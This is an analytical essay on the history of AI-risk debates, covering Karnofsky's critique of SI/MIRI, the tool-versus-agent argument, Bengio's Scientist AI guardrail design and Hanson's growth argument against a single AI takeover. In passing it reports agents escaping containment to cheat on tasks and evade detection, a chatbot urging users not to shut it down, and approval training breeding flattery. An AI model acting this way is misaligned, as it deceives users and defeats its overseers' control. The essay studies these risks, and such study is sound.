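Karnofsky also cited the 2009 theft of $118,803 from SI, about 22% of its $541,080 budget that year. He thought a theft that large pointed to a major failure in hiring or financial controls, and he had not seen a satisfactory public explanation.

Karnofsky advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable gifts until the donor picks a recipient. He thought withholding money would do more for SI's mission than giving it, because it would push SI to improve. He still considered preventing global catastrophes a promising cause and planned to investigate it.

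A badly run charity can still be right about a risk, so SI's poor record does not bear directly on whether AI is dangerous. But Karnofsky treated that record partly as evidence about SI's ideas. He reasoned that if its claims were so important and its arguments so good, SI should have won over more impressive people.

### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, had read a draft of Karnofsky's post and already agreed with many of its complaints about the organisation. In a comment under the post, he listed what had changed since he and a new development director arrived. SI now had a working donor database, a strategic plan, monthly progress reports, and three or four people regularly checking its bank accounts. He said this brought SI up to a "basic" level of function, and that when he first worked there as an intern in April 2011, he had felt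 uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate. He blamed the earlier problems on a lack of rationality more than a lack of money, since most of the remedies were in *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*.

Muehlhauser's full answer followed in July 2012. Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response, and SI's came to about 14,000, including a separate essay by Yudkowsky on tool AI. Muehlhauser conceded that SI's arguments were often vague, that it had few impressive endorsements and hadn't tried very hard to get them, and that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He said SI had concentrated on building a movement because research on Friendly AI would need a few million dollars a year and a supply of first-rate mathematicians, and SI had neither.

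He mostly agreed with Karnofsky about the risk of launching a supposedly Friendly AI. SI had been saying for years that Friendly AI was extremely hard, and he added ways to fail that Karnofsky had left out, such as an AI whose values shift when it revises its basic picture of the world. He argued that the objection mattered only if there was a safer alternative, so the disagreement depended on whether tool AI was one.

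His answer on conjunctions was more interesting. Many people, he wrote, thought that SI's case depended on a sudden takeoff, and it didn't. He restated it like this:

1. Machines will eventually perform most tasks, because they are easy to copy and modify.
2. Machines don't necessarily do things we like.
3. There are things we can do to make it more likely that they will.
4. We should do those things now, because the problems may take a long time to solve and the incentives to solve them are poor.

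He added that the spare hardware SI had mentioned in 2010, which he called a computing overhang, could bring rapid change without any self-improvement, because one human-level AI could become ten billion as fast as files can be copied.

This version drops the assumption that Karnofsky found least plausible, and its first two steps are hard to dismiss. But it is a weaker argument for SI, because someone could accept all four steps and still fund computer security, academic machine learning research, or a different institute. Muehlhauser answered that SI wanted to host experts on the whole problem, whose work would include judging which research was likely to be made obsolete by later developments.

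Karnofsky replied that his criticisms did lose force if SI's mission was that broad, but that a broad mission raised the standard SI had to meet. Donors can fairly easily check on a group that promises a theory of safe utility functions by asking what it has produced and who else is working on it. A group that promises to reduce AI risk by whatever means work is asking donors to trust its general excellence. Muehlhauser had offered Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, his Harry Potter fan fiction and SI's annual conference as evidence of that excellence. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough.

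Karnofsky also thought it was not enough for Muehlhauser to show that AI is an overwhelmingly important problem and that SI compares well with the few others working on it, because Karnofsky was comparing SI with every charity asking for money. In his view, Muehlhauser had explained how good it would be to solve the problem, but not how likely a donor was to help solve it. He also denied that his fear of an untested launch depended on tool AI. If tools turned out to be no safer, he thought there might be other approaches that SI hadn't considered, or that nobody could think of until the technology improved.

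### Talking it over, 2013 and 2014

In October 2013 Karnofsky called a meeting with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, whose institute was by then called MIRI. He brought Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysicist at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science. All three had been criticising MIRI's strategy without being sure what it was. In MIRI's (2014) summary of their disagreements, Karnofsky held that people would best solve the hardest problems of Friendly AI later, with more advanced tools. Yudkowsky feared that there might be no time left to use those tools once they were good enough.

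The transcript released by MIRI (2014) shows why the participants disagreed about feedback, which was the basis of Karnofsky's first 90% figure. Yudkowsky accepted that testing works when the future resembles the test. If you draw a thousand times from a well-mixed barrel without a failure, you can trust the next draw. But he argued that a machine that becomes superintelligent, or rewrites itself, faces conditions that nobody could test beforehand, so its good behaviour in earlier trials is much weaker evidence. Steinhardt doubted that a system which spreads its decisions over many parts, as a brain does, would suddenly do something disastrous after behaving well ten thousand times. If Yudkowsky is right, no experiments can fully meet Karnofsky's demand, and the 90% risk applies to anyone who builds such a machine, however patient they are.

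They met again in January 2014, without Amodei and Steinhardt. Karnofsky came closest in this period to giving a low estimate when he said, "I see existential risks as really low probabilities in general" (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014). He meant human extinction from any cause, and his examples were bioterrorism and climate change, which he thought were far more likely to cause a lesser catastrophe. He expected Yudkowsky to call AI a special case. Yudkowsky agreed with him about climate change, and said that people who worry about extinction tend to expect something strange and unprecedented to decide humanity's future, whereas Karnofsky expected present trends to continue.

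By 2014, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky held similar views on what to do. According to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), Karnofsky said there was "not nearly enough funding" for preventing existential risks, and that Good Ventures, the foundation GiveWell advised, would probably do something about them. He objected to people who reached that conclusion from the size of the future alone, without checking whether anyone was already working on the problem. Yudkowsky agreed with this objection. When Yudkowsky asked whether their whole disagreement came from how each of them expected AI to develop, Karnofsky said that was possible.

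### The change of mind

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, announced that he had gone from sceptic to advocate on AI risk. He was by then running the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell Labs. Open Philanthropy's longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, explains the reasoning behind his 2012 position. He had assumed that any really important topic would have a community of experts, and that if the experts ignored SI, they must have strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish. His best guess at the counterargument was the difference between tools and agents.

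Karnofsky then sought out experts. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks MIRI described, or afraid of looking unserious, and did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing them. In early 2014 his staff began interviewing researchers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley (GiveWell, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*, 2014). That summer Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length case for the danger. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and found its message very similar to MIRI's, and he would have confidently predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it won a good deal of praise, Russell agreed that there was a problem, and none of the criticisms Karnofsky saw seemed compelling. Nobody in the field used his tool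 argument. Reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that researchers had no unstated counterarguments.

Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the question than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He also thought that MIRI had become better run, and that its people generally did not rely on tiny probabilities but expected to be able to argue for probabilities of at least 1% or at least 10%. He mentioned that he now shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had strong ties to people worried about AI, and said he thought this was a minor influence on him.

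Most of this evidence concerns the experts rather than AI itself. Karnofsky had treated their silence as a sign that SI was wrong, and then learned that most of them had not examined the question. This removes a reason for doubt, but neither it nor praise for a book shows that catastrophe is likely. He also gave some technical reasons, chiefly that progress in machine learning had made him less sure that people could build transparent tools. By early 2015 he considered it a real risk that powerful AI would have goals at odds with human values. This is hard to reconcile with his 2012 estimate that the difference between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would almost certainly not matter.

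In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped to fund a research programme on AI safety run by the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research, and a further $3.75 million in 2017. In a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argued that machines no smarter than people could overpower humanity if there were enough copies of them. Muehlhauser had made much the same point to him ten years earlier, in his argument about a computing overhang.

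Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in April 2024, according to the organization. In early 2025 he joined Anthropic, which Amodei had co-founded, to work on safety. He no longer doubts that the danger deserves serious money and effort. But working on safety at a company that builds and tests the most advanced models fits the belief behind his first objection to SI, that nobody gets a complicated thing right without trying it out.

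## The tool AI argument

Karnofsky placed the tool AI objection between the two objections that carry his 90% figures, but gave it no figure. SI assumed that an AGI would have a utility function and act to maximize it. Karnofsky thought an AGI could just as well work as a tool, like Google Maps, and that SI had barely argued otherwise. Yudkowsky left most of the response to Karnofsky's post to his colleagues but answered this objection himself.

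### Tools, agents and oracles

Google Maps compares possible routes, scores each one on things like distance and likely traffic, and shows the driver the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called a program like this a tool. A tool calculates which action would maximize some parameter, given its data, then shows the user that action, its likely consequences and some alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

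Karnofsky thought all of an AI's intelligence was in the calculation, so he saw no reason why programmers would have to add an instruction to act on the result. Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show Jeopardy!, but it could just as easily have listed its best candidates with a score beside each.

Karnofsky admitted that one can fit a utility function to the behaviour of Google Maps, as to any behaviour. But Google Maps isn't trying to bring anything about, so it has no reason to trick the driver. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he thought describing it as "wanting" something was a category error.

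SI's writers had discussed a similar idea, the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Karnofsky found two versions of it. In one, the makers of an Unfriendly AI keep it in a box and let out only its answers. In the other, they give the AI the goal of answering helpfully, which he thought was probably as hard to specify as Friendliness. Unlike a tool, both kinds of oracle have goals. Karnofsky hadn't always made this distinction. When Tallinn told him in 2011 about Bostrom's three classes of AGI (oracles, genies that fulfil wishes, and sovereigns with an open-ended mandate to act in the world), Karnofsky replied that his own design was a form of oracle.

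Karnofsky complained that SI's sources assumed what they needed to prove. Omohundro's paper on the goals AIs are likely to have, for instance, defines an AI as a system that has goals and acts in the world to reach them. The closest thing to an argument he found was an old essay by Yudkowsky, who wrote that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because good answers are a tiny fraction of all possible answers. Karnofsky thought this was vague and ignored existing software that finds good answers without acting on them.

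### The program in the Tallinn emails

Karnofsky had sketched a tool AGI a year earlier. His simplest version had two lines, one to predict the outcome of a hypothetical action and one to print the prediction. Karnofsky and Tallinn spent several weeks arguing over a longer version, which works like this:

1. `construct_utility_function` turns what the user types into a rule for scoring outcomes.
2. `prediction_function` takes an action from a fixed list of all possible actions and forecasts its outcome from a fixed set of data.
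3. The program scores that outcome. If the score is the highest so far, it stores the score and the action.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the end of the list.
5. `report` shows the user the best action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

The tool contains a utility function, but it gets a new one with each question and uses it only for ranking. Karnofsky thought that `prediction_function` was the only part that had to do something existing people and computers could not. When he asked Tallinn which part worried him, Tallinn named the same function.

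Tallinn feared that a powerful enough calculation might have harmful side effects. A machine given an extremely hard mathematical question might, for example, seize more hardware to work out the answer. Karnofsky replied that a program that compares actions must be able to estimate their results without performing them, as people do, and that he couldn't see how evaluating a formula would interfere with the world. Tallinn compared the function to a rug that hid all the potential problems.

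His other worry was that someone could easily turn this program into an agent. A short "master" program could repeatedly ask the tool for the best next step and carry out each answer. In Tallinn's example, it asks which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that such a loop was probably easy to add, but wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect it to the car, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". But Yudkowsky pointed out the following year that AI programmers were more interested in self-driving cars than in "just" doing Google Maps.

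### Three replies Karnofsky expected

By 2012 Karnofsky had heard three replies often enough to answer them in advance.

Many people told him that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own source code, and that such a program must be an agent. He answered that self-improving software had not led to many "explosions" so far. He also thought that developers could get a better tool by putting one through a fixed number of rounds of improvement, or by stopping it at a set level of intelligence. Software able to improve itself this way would probably already be a strong AGI, so people could use it as a tool before they let it change itself.

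Others said that a tool would need to collect data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky's tool treats its data as fixed, apart perhaps from a few safe actions such as running a Google search. If it needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why. People could gradually give it more freedom, dropping each step of human review once experience showed it was unnecessary. This is a sensible way to manage a machine, but it would gradually turn the tool into an agent.

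The third reply was that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. Karnofsky did not really dispute this, but he argued that anyone that reckless would also be too reckless to use a theory of Friendliness, because using it would slow the project down. He saw the remedy as security measures that stop people from launching agents. A commenter on LessWrong objected that a reckless programmer might well use such a theory if SI had already turned it into code that was easy to add.

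The answer about a race for power is a larger concession than the other two. It may show that SI was working on the wrong remedy, but it doesn't show that the danger was any smaller.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky published his reply in June 2012. He called Karnofsky's design a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", a name that rejects the distinction Karnofsky had drawn.

Yudkowsky first argued that a tool AGI and an agent AGI would require much of the same work, because they would look much more alike inside than outside. Both would need a predictive model of the world, for instance, and in both cases somebody would have to work out how the machine is to find its user within that model. He compared saying that Friendly AI researchers could only help with agents to saying that an expert who improves sales for an orange company could not do it for a banana company. He would have wanted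 nearly the same team for either project. Ruling out self-modification would remove one part of the work, if that turned out to be possible.

Yudkowsky then went through the pseudocode. The program examines every possible action, which no real machine can do. If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, there are 10^20 plans, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A real planner has to search selectively, so its answer depends on which plans the search finds easily as well as on what the user wants. Yudkowsky counted four components that Karnofsky had named without explaining: one that understands what the user wants, one that models the world, one that picks a good plan without trying them all, and one that explains the plan to the user.

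Yudkowsky also doubted that people could build a superhuman planner by copying the brain's method of prediction onto faster hardware. Any Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but nobody finds such short solutions by intuition, and computer scientists worked for 30 years before they had a program that could find them. He argued that a machine better than humanity at problems like this must be able to do original research and write its own code.

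The explaining component also has a problem, because people can't always check or follow its explanations. If the machine predicts that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people can't check for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted, so they have to trust the answer. The full explanation of a chess computer's move is a tree of billions of positions.

The obvious fix is to make the machine choose explanations that people will understand, but Yudkowsky thought this would create other problems, because the machine would then be choosing its words for their effect on someone's mind. If it scores explanations by how closely the user's beliefs end up matching reality, it can still do harm with the truth. A LessWrong commenter imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine reports that death is certain and near, and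 the patient commits suicide in despair, which ends the disease at no cost. If the machine instead scores explanations by how good the final outcome is, it may tell people falsehoods that bring that outcome about.

Karnofsky could fairly have answered that Google Maps doesn't choose how to draw a route by predicting how the driver will react, so nothing would lead it to deceive the driver. But a fixed display can't explain why a protein will cure cancer, so the dispute depends on whether the part of a tool AGI that explains its results must also be intelligent. The protein example suggests that it must, at least for the questions that would make a tool AGI worth having.

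Yudkowsky also pointed out that most ordinary software acts without asking first. For example, computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they interact with. He added that SI had not been negligent in failing to discuss tool AI, since it had not been the obvious solution to pioneers such as John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good.

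### Karnofsky's rejoinder

Karnofsky answered in the comments by applying the idea to AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Nobody could run AIXI itself, but its definition is unusually precise, so both men could argue about the same equation. Karnofsky suggested that people could use a workable approximation of AIXI as a tool by asking it for the best plan and then asking about the plan's effects.

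Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not answer. It predicts what its sensors will register by combining a huge range of programs that might generate the data, and nobody knows what any of those programs represents. Even a machine that did understand the world would have to decide which effects to mention, because a list of every effect would never end. If one of two plans for getting your grandmother out of a burning house would destroy her music collection, the machine would have to know that music is valuable to recognize that the loss is worth mentioning.

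Karnofsky accepted that these problems were not trivial, but he pointed out that software developers routinely solve similar ones. Google Maps doesn't think like a person either, and he can't understand a printout of its calculations, but the map shows him the proposed route. Developers build such an interface, test it and improve it. He thought this was faster and safer than proving a program safe before running it, and he asked why AGI should be different.

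Yudkowsky answered that AI was already different. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms, and it would be hard to say why it recommended anything. He agreed that people should be able to understand an AGI and planned to keep parts of his own design readable, but he expected doing so to be perhaps 30% of the total difficulty and thought his plans might fail there. Karnofsky guessed that the Netflix programmers had good ways to see why their system made its choices. He asked SI for detailed examples of software where the tool approach had not worked.

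Karnofsky was right to ask for examples, since Yudkowsky had mostly offered reasons why things might go wrong. But by 2016, progress in machine learning had made Karnofsky less confident that people could build transparent tools.

### Why people would build agents anyway

Yudkowsky's remark about trading programs suggests a different objection, which applies even if tool AIs are possible and safe. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that people will replace tools with agents because agents perform better.

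Part of this argument is about speed. As a tool gets faster, waiting for a person's approval slows the process by a larger factor. Suppose a program takes nine minutes to reach a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person saves only a tenth of the time. If the program becomes a hundred times faster, it reaches a decision in 5.4 seconds but approval still takes a minute, so removing the person makes the process about twelve times faster.

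People may also stop contributing anything useful to an AI's decisions. Gwern gave the example of "advanced chess", where a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mainly chose among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as a misplaced click, and the human's job shrank to preparing openings. Chess may make the argument look stronger than it is, because a bad move soon leads to a lost game. Human checks are more useful when mistakes are rare, enormous and slow to appear, and Gwern acknowledged that regulation and fear of such disasters might slow the change.

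Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. An agent can decide which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a question, so it should become better even at the prediction that tools specialize in. It can also do whatever a tool can by only answering questions, so it should never perform worse, provided it can learn when other actions don't help.

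Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave more weight to safety. He thought that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, would be fairly easy to confine, and that people could check some of its answers with little effort. But an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easier questions or change the world to make it easier to predict, and people could misuse even a safe one. He also warned that tool software, once capable enough, could find dangerous, "creative" plans, so that even a planner with no goals of its own could give its user a disastrous one.

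### Possible, safer or the default

In 2012, Karnofsky believed that tool AGI was possible and would be "far more safe" than an agent. He also believed that it should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", because nearly all software could run as a tool and usually did. He was less sure of a supporting idea, that any intelligence must consider and score its options in separate steps before acting.

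Karnofsky called tool AI dangerous in his 2012 post, and he had told Tallinn that the program he envisioned would be "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted.

If a tool AGI is possible, SI has to argue for its assumption that AGI will be an agent, but the assumption may still be true. If tools are safer, people have a reason to prefer them. Only the claim about the default lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe by much, and only if it holds for almost everyone who builds an AGI. Tallinn recognized this in 2011, when he summed up Karnofsky's position as at least a 99% chance that the first AGI would be a tool, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his view but was perhaps close enough. Tallinn put the chance of all three below 10%, and probably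 below 1%.

The objection therefore attacks a premise, the second of the six points in Karnofsky's summary of SI's case. In the invented calculation that gave a total risk of 0.18, the chance that an AGI is an agent was 0.8. This chance would have to fall below about 0.044 to bring the total below Yudkowsky's threshold of 1%. Showing that people could build tools isn't enough to justify so large a cut. Karnofsky also used the objection against the step from risk to action, because he thought SI's planning for agents was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind of machine.

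### What people built

In April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether they could now judge which side had predicted better. JP Addison thought "both were fairly wrong", because AI had become far more general than the tool camp expected but was still "extremely non-agentic". Addison had expected so much ability to require agency. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed that the models were so non-agentic, because they were predicting humans, who are agents, and Microsoft's chatbot had tried to talk users out of shutting it down. Another reader thought the distinction hardly mattered, because the danger lies in plans good enough to steer the future, whoever carries them out.

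Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said he would count himself very wrong if, five years later, the most advanced systems were still "basically autocomplete", unable to take long series of actions without a human or to keep learning as they went, despite no coordinated effort to hold agents back. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of West's post credited Karnofsky with foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because people were turning the models into agents as fast as they could.

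Kokotajlo didn't need the full five years. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026) describes how the uses of language models have broadened from answering questions to assisting people and then to acting as general-purpose agents. The same model can often serve as a chatbot or, when connected to other software and run in a loop, as an agent, which is more or less the master program that Tallinn described in 2011. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, writes in the blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that in 2026 some agents took actions that would count as crimes if a person took them, escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection.

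So the prediction about the default has failed. The claim that tools were possible has held up better, since the early chatbots were general and did little except answer. The claim that tools are safer is harder to judge, because the chatbots did not work as Karnofsky had imagined. He expected people to understand prediction first and then program it, and he doubted that a machine could acquire general intelligence by trial and error without a perfect simulation of the world. Instead, developers trained models on vast amounts of human writing and then rewarded them for answers that people approved of. Nobody wrote a separate scoring step that a programmer could inspect.

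Rewarding approved answers also brings back the problem Yudkowsky raised about explanations, because it trains a model, even one that only talks, to say things for their effect on the listener. One familiar result is flattery.

### Scientist AI

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and has since set out to build something close to Karnofsky's tool. He and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances (the ability to act on the world), and want to increase the first while limiting the other two. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The governments of Canada and Germany have since given it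 300 million Canadian dollars, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design built around a Predictor, which takes a statement and estimates the probability that it is true. This is in effect Karnofsky's `prediction_function`, the part that worried Tallinn. Karnofsky assumed that a predictor would have no goals, and Bengio and colleagues try to explain how to train one that doesn't acquire them. They note that earlier researchers on oracles tried to find ways to contain a superintelligence once it existed, whereas they want to train the machine so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

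They rely on two requirements. The first concerns the training data. If a pamphlet says that a river is safe to drink from, the Predictor must learn that this pamphlet said so on this date, not that the river is safe, and it has to explain why somebody would write that. It should then learn about human motives without imitating them. The second requirement, consequence invariance, is that training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. That rules out rewards for user approval and the pressure to manipulate that they create.

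Separate, auditable code handles any actions. Before that code releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the harm the release might cause. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with giving no answer.

The main result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. To get a harmful plan past the check, the Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. As an illustration, if this took 20 independent errors, each with a one-in-ten chance of happening by accident, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10^20. The errors may not be independent, however, since a single bad disposition could produce all of them. Bengio and colleagues answer that nothing in the training rewards such a disposition, so it could arise only by accident, and they argue that predictors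 with one are rare to begin with. The proof assumes this rarity, so it doesn't establish the conclusion unless the assumption is true.

Even if the bound holds, it covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor, not ordinary errors or misuse by people, the risk that worried Karnofsky most in 2011. Bengio and colleagues specify what rewriting the training data must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm for it. They propose experiments to test their assumptions, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), but have not yet reported results. The LessWrong post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the design would have the same alignment failures as agents, and that the training method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons.

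Gwern's argument also applies to Scientist AI. Agents learn to act well by being rewarded for changing the world, which the training rule forbids, so a Scientist AI may struggle to compete with them. LawZero expects to use it partly as a guardrail that checks what other companies' systems are about to do and blocks anything too harmful. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and recommends combining the Predictor's forecasts with independent verification and operational controls. LawZero is also researching agentic systems built on the Predictor, but the safety proof does not cover those systems.

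## Robin Hanson's argument from the history of economic growth

An AI that acts for itself can overpower humanity only if it gets far ahead of everyone else. Robin Hanson thought a single AI project was very unlikely to gain such a lead, and he based much of his case on economic history.

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, trained as a physicist and worked on AI as a computer researcher for nine years before earning a doctorate in social science. In 2008 he and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. That June, Hanson posted several pieces there on how economic growth had sped up in the past and what that implied about AI. Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which Plato reasons that death must be like sleep, and Hanson complained that Yudkowsky wasn't speaking plainly. They discussed it at a conference in Oxford, then argued at length on the blog that November and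 December. MIRI collected the exchange in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

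### Extrapolating from past jumps

In *Outside View of Singularity*, one of the June posts, Hanson used a distinction from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo. Taking an inside view of a project means imagining step by step how it will unfold, while taking an outside view means looking at how similar cases turned out. Hanson thought people relied too much on inside views because they forget how quickly errors pile up when they reason about details. For AI, the similar cases he chose were the few times when economic growth had suddenly become much faster.

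Hanson set out his growth figures in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). In roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, the human population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million. That is between eight and nine doublings, or about one every quarter of a million years. For farming and industry, he used estimates of world output instead of population.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the era before |
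|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

If the next speed-up falls between those two factors, 60 and 250, a doubling time of 15 years will shrink to between about three weeks and three months. Hanson wrote "from a week to a month". His figures fit better with a starting doubling time of about six years, which comes from an earlier paper. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. In the version he preferred, industry is still taking over from farming, and output will double every 6.3 years once that transition is complete. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 and by 60 gives about nine days and about five and a half weeks.

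Because about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, Hanson thought such a jump would have to come from something that replaced human labour or greatly improved it. His favoured candidate was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a person's brain in fine detail and running a working copy on a computer. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars and the millionth copy a few thousand. He calculated that if the change came as gradually as the industrial revolution did, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first visible sign, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

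So Hanson expected an explosion too. In his version the whole economy explodes, and no single machine leaves it behind.

### Who gained from each jump

The growth figures alone don't show that the gains would be spread out. Hanson based that claim on *History of Transition Inequality*, posted the day before, where he compared how much the people who started each jump gained from it.

Hanson thought the first many-celled organisms were probably a tiny lineage that soon dominated the metabolism of life on Earth. Later waves of early humans leaving Africa seem to have almost completely displaced earlier ones. Invading farmers gained less, accounting for only about 20% to 50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali. The rest descended from locals who had learned to farm in time to survive. Industry brought a still smaller advantage. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people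 in 1500 and has about 4% now, and even after allowing for descendants elsewhere, he put its gain at less than a factor of 2.5.

He suggested three reasons for the decline. As people get better at sharing information, a new idea can spread without its inventors replacing everyone else. Economies have come to depend on one another over larger areas, so Britain, which started the industrial revolution, gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. And as growth speeds up, fewer generations fit into each doubling, so the pioneers have less time to outbreed their rivals. Hanson admitted that the last reason depends on the length of a generation. That is a large exception for AI, since a program can be copied in minutes. He thought the other two trends were robust, and concluded that the next jump would bring moderate inequality and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

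Commenters on Overcoming Bias raised good objections. Anyone can watch a neighbour sow seeds, but the owner of an AI can keep its code on a private server. An AI in a basement might also not need to trade with or learn from anyone.

Another reader thought Hanson should have measured power rather than descendants. Hanson had acknowledged that Western Europe gained more in output than in descendants. It gained far more in power, since by 1900 a handful of industrial countries ruled much of the planet. Power is the relevant measure because SI was worried about a machine that could overpower everyone else, and by that measure it isn't clear that the advantage shrank between farming and industry.

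### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in November, when Hanson asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist reading the business plan of a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions on improving them in secret, using each better version to make the next, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

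Hanson thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying to pull a small group ahead of everyone else by having it improve its own tools. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at thinking, including at building better computer tools. He led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. He never claimed that his team would take over the world. But he understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier and in more detail than almost anyone, and his tools improved one another unusually directly. His team looked like a good candidate to pull ahead, if any small group could.

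Engelbart's team did not come to dominate anything. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have changed much, because useful tools need thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community. He asked why, if the UberTool plan is implausible, anyone should believe the same story about a small team of AI minds.

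Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools made it easier to type and rearrange text, but the hard part of invention happens in the brain, which no software of the time could improve. A tool that seems to make its users 20% more productive might make them only 2% better at inventing the next tool. The team also got nearly all its technology from outside. If a team makes 1% of the progress it uses and becomes 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by half a percent. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out when each split atom causes fewer than one more to split on average. In his view, an AI that does its own research and improves its own thinking would put far more of its gains into further improvement.

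The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström mostly agreed with Yudkowsky but wasn't sure Yudkowsky's argument was enough. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013) he supposed that writing takes up 2% of research and that an AI's thinking would make up 90%. Improving the writing soon stops helping because the rest of the work becomes the bottleneck, and the same might happen with thinking. Even if 90% of the work took no time, the remaining 10% would limit research to ten times its old speed. Yudkowsky needs the AI to speed up the rest as well, for instance by designing better laboratories or factories. Häggström thought it might, but wondered why the same defence wouldn't work for a word processor.

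I think the difference of degree matters more than Häggström thought, since a tenfold speed-up is enormous and a 2% one is barely noticeable. But a tenfold speed-up falls well short of the explosion Yudkowsky described.

### Yudkowsky's reply: the optimizer was fixed

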